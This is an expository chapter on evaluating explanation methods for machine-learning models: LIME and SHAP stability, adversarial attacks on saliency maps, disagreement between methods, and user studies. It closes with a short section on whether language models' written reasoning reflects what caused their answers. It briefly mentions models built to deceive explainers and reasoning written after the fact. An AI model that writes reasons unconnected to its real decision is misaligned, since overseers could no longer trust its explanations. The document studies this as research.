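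### Reruns with a new seed

LIME is the usual example of a method whose explanations depend on the seed. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, describe its steps for tabular data:

1. Draw new points at random from a normal distribution fitted to each feature, treating the features as independent.
2. Give each point a weight that shrinks with its distance from the applicant.
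3. Run the model on every point.
4. Put the features on a common scale and keep the p most useful ones, usually with a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Only the first step is random, but a different set of points can change both the features LIME keeps and their coefficients. Visani and colleagues propose two indices, both calculated from repeated calls for one applicant. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) takes every pair of calls, divides the number of features they share by p, and averages the results. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how often the 95% confidence intervals around each coefficient overlap between two calls. Both indices run from 0 to 100.

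One study tested LIME on a credit model with 20 features, built from the records of several Italian lenders. It ran LIME ten times for one borrower, keeping seven features each time. One choice of settings gave consistent explanations, while another gave a different regression each time. Calculating the stability indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, so a lender could check ten thousand explanations in a little over a day.

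Two calls that each picked 7 of 20 features at random would share 35% of their picks on average, so a VSI of 35 is no better than chance in that case. A high CSI is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. If the intervals are accurate, two of them overlap about 99.4% of the time whether LIME drew 50 points or 50,000, because drawing fewer points makes the coefficients more variable but also widens the intervals. The CSI drops mainly when the intervals are too narrow for the real variation between calls.

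Developers can also make LIME more stable by making it less local. If LIME weighted all of the toy lender's eight possible applicants equally, its best linear fit would be 0.25 for low income, 0.25 for a short history and 0.20 for a missed payment. Every applicant would get that explanation, including Y, for whom low income accounts for 0.50. *OptiLIME* (2020) therefore looks for the most stable settings among those where the linear model still fits the nearby outputs well.

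LIME's stability also depends on the model. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) measured VSI for two types of classifier on the same datasets. For LIME, the VSI scores on the two classifiers had a rank correlation of only about 0.43, compared with 0.88 for the paper's own method. A developer who finds LIME stable on one model should therefore test it again after switching to another.

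### Intervals and certified rankings

Visani and colleagues need several runs, but a single run can also provide an estimate of its own sampling error. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, built Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP, called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, that return an interval for each attribution. In a simplified setting where each feature is present or absent with probability 1/2, the variance of an attribution is roughly

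variance = 4s² / (π̄N)

Here N is the number of altered inputs, π̄ is their average weight, and s² is the weighted average of the squared gap between the model's outputs and the linear fit. X's linear fit is off from the true score by 0.125 for every combination of features. With 100 altered inputs of equal weight, the standard error is 0.025 and the 95% interval for low income runs from about 0.20 to 0.30. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many inputs.

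Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by calculating them from 100 altered inputs and checking how often they contained the value that the same method gave with 10,000. Across 13 sets of tabular data and images, the 95% intervals contained that value 91.4% to 97.2% of the time for BayesLIME and 87.9% to 98.4% of the time for BayesSHAP. These percentages measure how often the method's intervals are right across many cases, which is the basis for confidence in the interval for any single explanation.

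The two methods also return a separate estimate of how badly the linear model fits. More sampling shrinks the interval towards zero, but it does not reduce the misfit. For X, the gap of 0.125 would remain after a million runs. Slack and colleagues warn that their methods may fail to capture a model that is highly non-linear near the input.

The lender's letter names reasons without giving numbers, so it may be enough to know that the right features came out on top. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the top feature's lead over every other feature is too large to be sampling noise. When the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, the test reduces to a familiar comparison:

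(φ₁ − φ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) > z

φ₁ and φ₂ are the two largest attributions, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard errors, and z is 1.96 for an error rate of 5%. If the top feature passes, the procedure tests the second against everything below it, and so on until a test fails. Another version checks only whether the top K features are the right set, in any order.

For X, low income and short credit history tie at 0.25, so no amount of sampling can establish which comes first. But the letter only has to name the two features, not rank them, and both are 0.05 above the missed payment. About 100 samples per feature should be enough to detect that difference, according to Goldwasser and Hooker's sample-size formula.

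They tested the procedures on five datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. Even on the worst input, the share of runs that certified a wrong ranking or set never exceeded the chosen error rate. The guarantee assumes independent, normally distributed estimates, but it also held for KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, whose estimates are mildly correlated. On German credit data, the procedure could not certify even the top feature for more than a quarter of inputs at an error rate of 5%. A lender that reports the top reason without such a test may be giving one that would change with a different random seed.

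Sampling and retesting until the test passes raises the chance of a false pass. Goldwasser and Hooker provide two algorithms that sample until they can certify the ranking while controlling the error rate. A certified ranking is the one the method would return with unlimited samples, but it may still be unfaithful to the model.

### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure how quickly an explanation can change as the input changes:

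L(x) = max of ‖E(f, x) − E(f, x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over inputs x′ within distance ε of x

This is the local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, so lower values mean more stability. When small continuous changes make no sense, x′ ranges over real data points near x instead. X and Y are a distance of 1 apart and their Shapley values differ by 0.25 on each of two features, so the ratio for this pair is about 0.35.

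The measure has no ideal value, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it only to compare methods. Even these comparisons can mislead because the measure depends on the scale of the attributions. Dividing every attribution by ten would make a method look ten times as stable. Random sampling also distorts the measure. If two runs of LIME differ by 0.02 because of the seed, and the evaluator compares inputs only 0.01 apart, the seed alone adds about 2 to the ratio. Fixing the seed or averaging many runs reduces the problem. Slack and colleagues found their Bayesian versions 53% more stable on average by this measure, and some of that gain may come from lower sampling noise.

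In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiments, LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring inputs for a neural network. Methods that alter the input and rerun the model were generally less stable than those based on gradients. For one photograph of a bull mastiff, though, a nearly invisible change lowered the model's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but made the gradient map look very different.

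Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, exploited this weakness in an attack that changes an image in up to 300 small steps, each chosen to make the explanation less like the original. The attack limits how much any pixel can change and returns only an image that keeps its predicted label. In one example, the explanation for a picture of a truck shifted from the truck to a cloud above it.

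Random noise also had a large effect. Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 correctly classified photographs and moved every pixel value up or down by 8. For all three attribution methods they tested, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. This overlap is less alarming when compared with the roughly 2% expected by chance in images of about 50,000 pixels. The overall shape of the maps also stayed largely intact, so much of the importance probably moved between nearby pixels. The deliberate attacks are stronger evidence of fragility because they moved the highlighted region itself.

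*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proved a limit on how fast explanations can change for two methods: SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and C-LIME, a version of LIME. Neither method's explanation can change by more than G/(2σ) per unit of distance between inputs, where G is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the spread of the noise. The limit holds for every input, so it is a result about the method. Doubling σ halves the limit, but the explanation then averages over a wider area and is less specific to the applicant.

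### Must similar applicants get similar explanations?

Developers usually treat a low Lipschitz estimate as a virtue, on the following reasoning:

1. Two inputs are similar.
2. The model gives them similar outputs.
3. So a good method should give them similar explanations.

The lender's applicants X and Y are a counterexample. They differ only in credit history, and both score 0.80, but removing low income changes X's score by 0 and Y's by 0.50. A method that reports this effect correctly has to report different values for X and Y. The conclusion does not follow because two equal outputs do not show how the model would respond if the applicants changed.

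The same thing happens with applicants who are much more alike than X and Y, who differ on one feature in three. In the earlier model, each thousand of debt adds 0.10 to the score up to 4,000 and subtracts 0.05 after that. Applicants who owe 3,999 and 4,001 get almost the same score, but a little more debt raises the first applicant's score and lowers the second's, so their gradients should have opposite signs. Their Shapley values for debt, by contrast, are both about 0.40 when the baseline is no debt, because those values compare each applicant with the baseline rather than with close neighbours.

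The argument works if we strengthen the second premise to require that the model respond similarly when the same changes are made to both inputs. For baseline Shapley, let v(S) be the score when only the features in S are switched from the baseline to the applicant's values. If v(S) differs between two applicants by at most ε for every S, then each feature's Shapley value differs between them by at most 2ε, because a Shapley value is an average of differences between two such scores. For X and Y, v(S) differs by 0.50 when S contains only credit history, so the bound allows their explanations to differ.

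An evaluator can therefore make the same changes to both inputs and compare how the model responds. If the responses match but the explanations differ, the method or its sampling noise is at fault. If the responses differ, the change in the explanation may be correct, and a method whose explanation stayed the same would be suspect. Ghorbani and colleagues accept a version of this point about their own attacks, saying that the gradient maps correctly describe the network's sensitivity before and after the attack and that the network itself is fragile.

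That defence may not satisfy a doctor who wants to know where to take a biopsy. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see its erratic behaviour, while someone using the model to learn about a disease needs to know which factors matter consistently across similar cases.

A method can easily be perfectly stable without explaining anything. If it gives every applicant the list (0.25, 0.25, 0.20), whatever the model or the input, its Lipschitz estimate is 0 and its output never changes with the seed. Low sensitivity is useful evidence only when a separate test shows that the explanation responds to the model.

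### Equally accurate models

Developers can often train many models that perform about equally well, and researchers call such a group of models a Rashomon set. Because low income and renting always coincide in the toy lender's records, a second model that used renting instead of income would give each person on file the same score as the first model. Its explanation for X would assign 0.25 to renting and 0 to low income. Each explanation would be correct for its own model, but the letter X received would depend on which model the lender happened to train.

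*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studied pairs of models that made identical predictions on a dataset. With an agreement threshold of 0.5, 35.4% of the pairs had materially conflicting explanations. The paper attributes the conflict to the type of model, so a developer who switches to another type should expect some explanations to change even if the predictions don't.

Other researchers measure this kind of variation in different ways. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) counts how many of their top k features two models share when they predict the same class for an input. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) trains several equivalent language models and correlates each one's explanation of a text with the average explanation from the others.

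Researchers can attribute such differences to the models only after ruling out the random seed as the cause. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) explains predictions for the same 200 patients with every model it compares. For logistic regression, SHAP always returns the same explanation for the same model and patient, so any change has to come from the model. LIME samples randomly, so its explanations would vary somewhat even if the model stayed fixed.

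If equally accurate models work differently, it is correct for their explanations to differ. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can use such differences to choose which model to deploy. They add that models that decide real cases in the same way should get the same explanation for those cases. LIME and SHAP fail to meet this requirement on the deceptive models that Dylan Slack and colleagues built.

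So a difference between models does not by itself count against the method or against X's letter. It matters more to a scientist looking for genes that cause a disease. If two equally accurate models rely on different genes, an explanation of either one is weak evidence about the disease, even if it describes that model perfectly.

### When methods disagree

In the remaining comparison, the seed, input and model stay fixed and the method changes. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be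 compared.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The right-hand column gives the average agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs divided into large regions:

| Measure | What it compares | LIME and KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both explanations contain | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both contain in the same position | 0.85 |
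| Sign agreement | Share that both contain with the same sign | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | Overall order of a chosen set of features | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.93 |

These are some of the highest figures in the study. When gradient-based methods ranked individual pixels of the same photographs, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. For a news article classifier, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

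The measures should be compared with the values expected by chance. On COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants, the researchers compared the five most important features from each explanation. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.60, and random choices would average 0.71. Rank correlation has no such floor, and 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants. Sampling noise cannot explain much of this disagreement, because the researchers calculated exact Shapley values on COMPAS and used enough samples elsewhere for the explanations to stabilize.

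A better account of the disagreement is that the methods calculate different quantities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods treat absent features the same way and share other choices such as the baseline. *GRANITE* (2026) also traces disagreement to how methods mask features and handle interactions, and looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree.

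The toy lender has such a region. Baseline Shapley and removing one feature at a time agree for everyone except applicants with both low income and a short history, such as X. Both sets of numbers for X are exact. The lender can infer from their disagreement that some of X's features interact, which neither explanation shows alone.

Settings within a single method can matter as much. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) divided numerical features into bins and compared the resulting explanations with those for the original features. It measured the noise from the random seed separately to avoid mistaking it for an effect of binning. LIME's attributions changed while the fit of its local linear model stayed essentially constant, so a developer who monitored only the fit would have missed the change.

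Practitioners have few good ways to resolve a disagreement between explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements where it was an option, but chose the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7.0% of those where it was. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third said that one explanation matched intuition better. Participants who gave the first kind of reason were judging a single explanation by its method's reputation, and those who gave the second were favouring plausibility over faithfulness.

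The paper also reports that 86% of responses about daily work described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. The figure comes from only 14 people. Seven had a personal rule, five had no solution and two would use a measure of fidelity. The responses suggest a problem, but the sample is too small to estimate how common it is.

Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that they are faithful either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. The resulting model may be easier to explain, but the agreement no longer independently confirms that the explanations are faithful, because the developer trained for it.

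### A narrow interval around X's low income

With about 9,600 altered inputs, the 95% interval for X's low income would shrink to between 0.245 and 0.255. A lender might take this as strong evidence that low income contributes 0.25. But the interval allows only for a change of seed, and every other change moves the attribution outside it:

| What changes | Attribution of low income |
|---|---|
| The seed | Usually 0.245 to 0.255 |
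| The applicant, from X to Y | 0.50 |
| The model, to one that uses renting instead of income | 0 |
| The method, to removing one feature at a time | 0 |
| The baseline, to an applicant with a short credit history | 0 |

All of these numbers are correct for what they measure. The interval shows that further sampling would hardly change X's attribution if the model, applicant, method and settings stay the same. It is not a range for the effect of a higher income, which is 0 for X.

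## What user studies show about explanations and about methods

Tests of faithfulness and stability don't measure how an explanation affects its readers, such as X, who will read the letter, or a loan officer, who may read thousands of explanations. Researchers measure this effect in three main ways: they ask people to rate explanations, test whether people can predict the model's output (a simulation test), or compare how well people do a real task with and without explanations. Such studies are rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers by keyword and found a human evaluation in 128, or 0.7%.

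| Measurement | What people do | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Say how good an explanation seems | One explanation, or the method if averaged |
| Forward simulation | Study explained examples, then predict the output on new inputs | The whole set of examples, so usually the method |
| Counterfactual simulation | Predict the output on an edited version of the explained input | One explanation, if enough people see it |
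| Task performance | Make a real decision | Usually the method |

In a counterfactual simulation test, the same explanation can pass or fail depending on the question. A researcher might ask X whether a higher income alone would have changed the decision. X's explanation attributes 0.25 to low income, so X would expect the score to fall from 0.80 to 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.50, X would correctly predict another refusal, but with a cut-off of 0.65, X would predict acceptance and be wrong, because the score stays at 0.80.

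### Ratings and simulation tests

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of simulation test with 32 undergraduates, who made 2,166 predictions about two classifiers. One classifier judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other judged whether people earned more than $50,000. The forward test had four steps:

1. Study 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
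2. Predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. Study the same examples again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the output for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the original inputs, so students could not succeed just by working out the correct answer themselves.

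Hase and Bansal tested LIME, anchors, a method that shows a similar known case, one that shows edits leading to a different prediction, and a combination of all four. LIME raised students' accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 8.8. The similar cases raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6. None of the other 18 estimates was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20, although these estimates are not independent because they group the same answers in two ways. Students always made predictions without explanations before making them with explanations, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

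The students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". On the income data, LIME had the highest average rating and improved accuracy the most. The combined explanations had the second-highest rating but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

Hase and Bansal also checked whether ratings of individual explanations predicted their usefulness. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. For incomes, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. They found no evidence that ratings predicted usefulness, but the data do not rule out an effect of five points per rating step, which would be substantial. The analysis also measured whether answers were correct rather than whether they improved, so it partly reflects how easy each question was. A high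 rating for X's letter would still be poor evidence that X understands the model better.

### Faithfulness scores and usefulness

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided the practice problem by assigning each participant to only one condition. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks. One model distinguished wolves from huskies partly by the background, another told two plant families apart by their leaves, and a third often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

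Each participant went through three rounds. In each round they studied five images with the model's predictions, usually with saliency maps, and then predicted its output for seven new images without maps. One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw maps of visually striking regions that a program had produced without using the model. The table gives accuracy relative to the group without maps, combined over the three rounds, so 1 means no benefit:

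| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

GradCAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly helped users with wolves and huskies. SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and the gradient significantly helped them with leaves, and no method helped with foxes. The gradient was among the least useful methods for wolves and huskies but tied for the most useful for leaves, so a developer could not have used the wolf and husky results to choose a method for the leaves.

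Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with faithfulness, as measured by a common deletion metric. The relationship was weak and possibly negative. On the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had the best faithfulness scores. This is a good reason not to use the metric to predict usefulness. The result is weaker evidence that faithfulness itself does not matter to users, because deletion metrics often give conflicting results and may measure faithfulness badly.

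Their explanation for the failure on foxes is that a saliency map shows which parts of an image the model used, but not which features it detected there. If the maps highlight the ears of both species, people still don't know which ear shape the model associates with which fox. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The idea is plausible, but the comparison covers only three tasks, and the evidence on failures comes from a single pair of species.

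These results apply to methods, not to individual maps. A participant who worked out that snow meant "wolf" might have learned it from only one of the 15 maps, and there is no way to tell from the test which one.

### Finding an unknown fault

The wolf task gave people a conspicuous background to notice. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could find a fault without being told what to look for. The researchers trained image classifiers to rely on irrelevant cues, such as a tag or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They told only one of two groups about possible irrelevant cues.

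| Median recommendation | Not told, sound model | Not told, faulty model | Told, sound model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who knew nothing about the cues did not conclusively reject the faulty model with any method. Those who knew about the cues rejected it only with TCAV, which measures how much a model relies on a user-defined concept. Someone therefore has to suspect a cue before they can use TCAV to test for it.

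The medians are slightly more encouraging than that conclusion. Among people who had not been warned, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the recommendation for the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. A reviewer who gives a 3 might investigate further, but would not have identified the fault.

When Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by computer, they also found that attribution methods often highlighted a tag the model did not use. To check a suspected cue, they advise explaining inputs that contain it. A map of a photograph without a tag has no tag to highlight, so a reviewer who sees only such maps can miss the fault even if every map is faithful. Similarly, an auditor who read only the explanations of applicants without missed payments would never see that the lender's model uses c, because baseline Shapley gives c a value of 0 for all of them.

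*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion that explanations fail at this task. It proposes a measure for comparing how well different types of explanation work for detecting unknown cues, and argues that some may be effective. But even if an explanation contains the evidence, a person still has to notice it.

### Two studies of fraud analysts

Students and online workers may use explanations differently from professionals. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) therefore worked with three fraud analysts who reviewed real purchases from an online shop. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with a model's risk score, and finally both with an explanation listing the six most important features. The researchers adjusted the sample so that half the purchases were fraudulent.

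*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with the same analysts but new purchases and a more realistic setup. It kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and used 500 purchases per condition instead of 200 or 300. It also added two fake explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

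Accuracy weights small and large purchases equally, so they also measured the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through mistakes. In their calculation, blocking a legitimate purchase cost 0.8 times its value and approving a fraudulent one cost three times its value.

| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Revenue lost, 2024 | Seconds, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
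| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | | | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant details | | | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the 2021 study, explanations appeared to recover much of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues call this improvement statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. In the 2024 study, explanations did not significantly change revenue, accuracy or the number of cases that analysts passed on, compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed analysts by about 16 seconds per case and TreeInterpreter by about 14.

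The new revenue measure cannot be the only reason for the different result, because the benefit also disappeared from plain accuracy. The fraud rate, the option to pass cases on or the larger sample may explain it, or the original improvement may have been luck. The researchers changed all of these together, so their study cannot separate the causes. (Accuracy is a poor measure here anyway, since approving every purchase would be right 85% of the time.)

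With real explanations, the share of decisions the analysts said they were sure about was more than ten percentage points higher than with the score alone. With fake explanations, their confidence fell back and they rated the information as much worse. They could evidently tell the two kinds apart, but they performed about as well with both.

The speeds are harder to compare because analysts saw SHAP before the other explanations and the fake ones last, by which time they may have learned to ignore unhelpful lists. The result is also about methods, since each analyst judged any given purchase under only one condition, and nobody can tell whether a particular explanation helped with a particular purchase.

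### The evidence in 2026

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles on classification tasks. People who got a model's predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Most of this benefit came from the predictions, since adding explanations to them improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores are normally distributed, a random person with both predictions and explanations would outperform a random person with predictions alone about 52.5% of the time.

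Even this average may be too high, because the effect was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias. It was 0.28 where the risk was high, 0.11 where Haag had some concerns, and 0.05 where the risk was low. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. The effects of feature attributions, similar cases and counterfactuals did not differ significantly.

Two other reviews also found that benefits are unreliable. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 studies of saliency maps, found some benefits but also many null results and some costs. Benefits were more common in tasks about the AI than in tasks about the image. Haag's small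 average effect does not contradict the better results from simulation tests, because Haag excluded those tests. Learning to predict a model does not necessarily help someone make the decision the model is advising on.

### Explanations are a sample too

A developer who runs a user study usually wants to know whether a method will help other people with other cases. The participants are a sample of possible users, and the explanations they see are a sample of what the method can produce, so recruiting more participants does not enlarge the sample of explanations.

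Statisticians handle both samples with a mixed-effects model. Write p for a person and i for an item, meaning one input with its explanation. Then

score(p, i) = α + skill(p) + ease(i) + [ β + b(p) + d(i) ] · shown(p, i) + noise

Here shown(p, i) is 1 if person p sees the explanation for item i and 0 otherwise, α is the average score without explanations, and β is the method's average benefit. The term b(p) is how much more explanations help person p than the average person, and d(i) is how much more the explanation for item i helps people than the average explanation does. The model is "mixed" because it combines fixed averages with terms that vary at random between people and items.

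If every person answers every item with and without the explanation, the standard error of the estimated benefit is roughly

standard error = √( SD_d² / items + SD_b² / people + SD_noise² / (items × people) )

where each SD is the standard deviation of the corresponding term, and the noise is that of one person's change on one item. Suppose the benefit varies between items with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Ten items then contribute 10/√10, or 3.2 points, to the standard error however many people take part. The next table also assumes a standard deviation of 10 points between people and 70 points of noise, which is realistic for the difference between two right-or-wrong answers. Every design compares 3,000 pairs of answers:

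| Items | People | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 30 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3 | 5.9 points |

Analyzing the first design without accounting for variation between items would give a standard error of only 1.4 points. If the method's true average benefit were zero, that analysis would still show a significant benefit or harm about 43% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

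Hase and Bansal accounted for variation among both users and items by resampling both when they calculated their intervals, which is one reason the intervals are wide. Colin and colleagues' main tests compare participants' scores. If participants in a condition saw the same images, those tests support conclusions about new people looking at those images, but not about new images. The fraud studies have the opposite weakness, with hundreds of purchases but only three analysts. This is less of a problem for the shop, which had only those three analysts available, than for another company that wants to use the result.

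The model also separates the benefit of a method from the benefit of one explanation, which is β + d(i) for an average user. If the average benefit is 5 points and the benefits of individual explanations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 31% of the explanations make people do worse. Finding out whether X's explanation is one of them would take a large study of its own. With the same assumptions, a study of 30 people would estimate the benefit of a single explanation with a standard error of about 13 points, and reducing that error to 3 points would take more than 550 people.

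### Hand-picked examples

Papers often illustrate a method with a few striking explanations. These examples show that the method can produce striking explanations, but not how often it does. If only 5% of a method's explanations are striking, a researcher who looks through 100 of them has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one to publish.

Results from user tests can mislead in the same way when someone selects them afterwards. Hase and Bansal discuss a film review for which correct predictions rose from three out of six to five after people saw explanations. If all six people were guessing, five or more would still be right 11% of the time, so a test with 32 such questions would produce three or four apparent successes by luck. They also discuss a failure and use both cases to suggest why explanations might or might not help. That is a reasonable use of chosen examples, but estimating how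 often the method helps requires a random sample.

### Better performance without faithfulness

Explanations can help people make better decisions without accurately describing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue this with a thought experiment in which an explanation system highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the right outputs and doubt the wrong ones. Their decisions improve, although every explanation misrepresents what the classifier did.

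Suppose the classifier answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. Someone who always accepts its answers will be right just as often, but someone who reverses the answer whenever the explanation highlights punctuation will always be right.

The example is artificial, since real explanation methods can't determine when the model is wrong. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right can help users. If the system highlighted punctuation for 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, users who reversed the answers with highlighted punctuation would be right 84% of the time. A real method could have a weaker version of this property by accident, for instance if its maps tend to look messy on difficult images.

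The same trick can work in a simulation test if users know the correct answer and see the explanation while predicting the classifier's output. They can take content words to mean that the classifier gave the correct answer, and punctuation to mean that it gave the other one. Colin and colleagues prevented this by removing explanations during the test. In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, users already knew the original output, and random highlighting would not help them predict the effect of an edit. Success in these tests is therefore better evidence of faithfulness than success in a real task, but it is not proof. In the lender's records, low income and renting always coincide, so people whom false explanations led to believe that the model uses renting would still predict its decisions on those records perfectly.

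Poor performance does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful either. A complete list of a neural network's parameters describes its computation exactly, as Colin and colleagues note, but nobody could use it to predict an output.

### When usefulness is the goal

For some purposes it may not matter whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that usefulness is worth measuring when a system supports human decisions, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman go further by defining the value of an explanation as the improvement it brings to a stated decision. An evaluator has to specify the possible actions, the unknown facts, how good each action is given each fact, and how likely the facts are. Then

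best expected result with information V = mean over V of [ the highest expected utility of any action, given V ]

The most that anyone could gain from V is the difference between the best result with it and the best result without any information about the case. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, an unnecessary one 0, and no biopsy 0.5. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimated that perfect use of the patient's data would add about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the value achievable without it. If the possible gain is close to zero, no explanation can help much, and an evaluator can find that out before recruiting participants.

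They also proved that an ideal decision-maker who already has the input and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the method computed the explanation from those two things. Explanations can help people only because people use that information imperfectly. The result does not apply to the system in the thought experiment, because that system also uses the right answer. The proof also assumes that the decision-maker knows how inputs, predictions and outcomes are related. Someone trying to discover how a model works does not know this, and could still learn from an explanation.

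This approach suits the fraud analysts because the shop wants fast and correct decisions. An explanation that reliably led to them would be valuable even if it misrepresented the model.

X's letter needs to be accurate as well as useful. If the lender wrongly told X that the missed payment was the main reason for the refusal, X might still pay on time from then on and have a better chance with the next application.

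## Written reasoning from language models

A language model can explain its own decisions in writing. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application, reasons in writing and then accepts or refuses. The explanation of X's refusal is a single text, and the explanation method is the procedure for eliciting such texts from the model. The method includes the prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model writes its reasons before the answer, as a chain of thought, or afterwards.

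Unlike a list of Shapley values, a chain of thought can help cause the answer it explains. The model uses its written reasoning as input when it generates the answer, so a wrong step can lead to a wrong decision. But a model can also generate reasons for an answer that was in effect already determined, and this text may look the same as reasoning that helped cause the answer.

### The hint test

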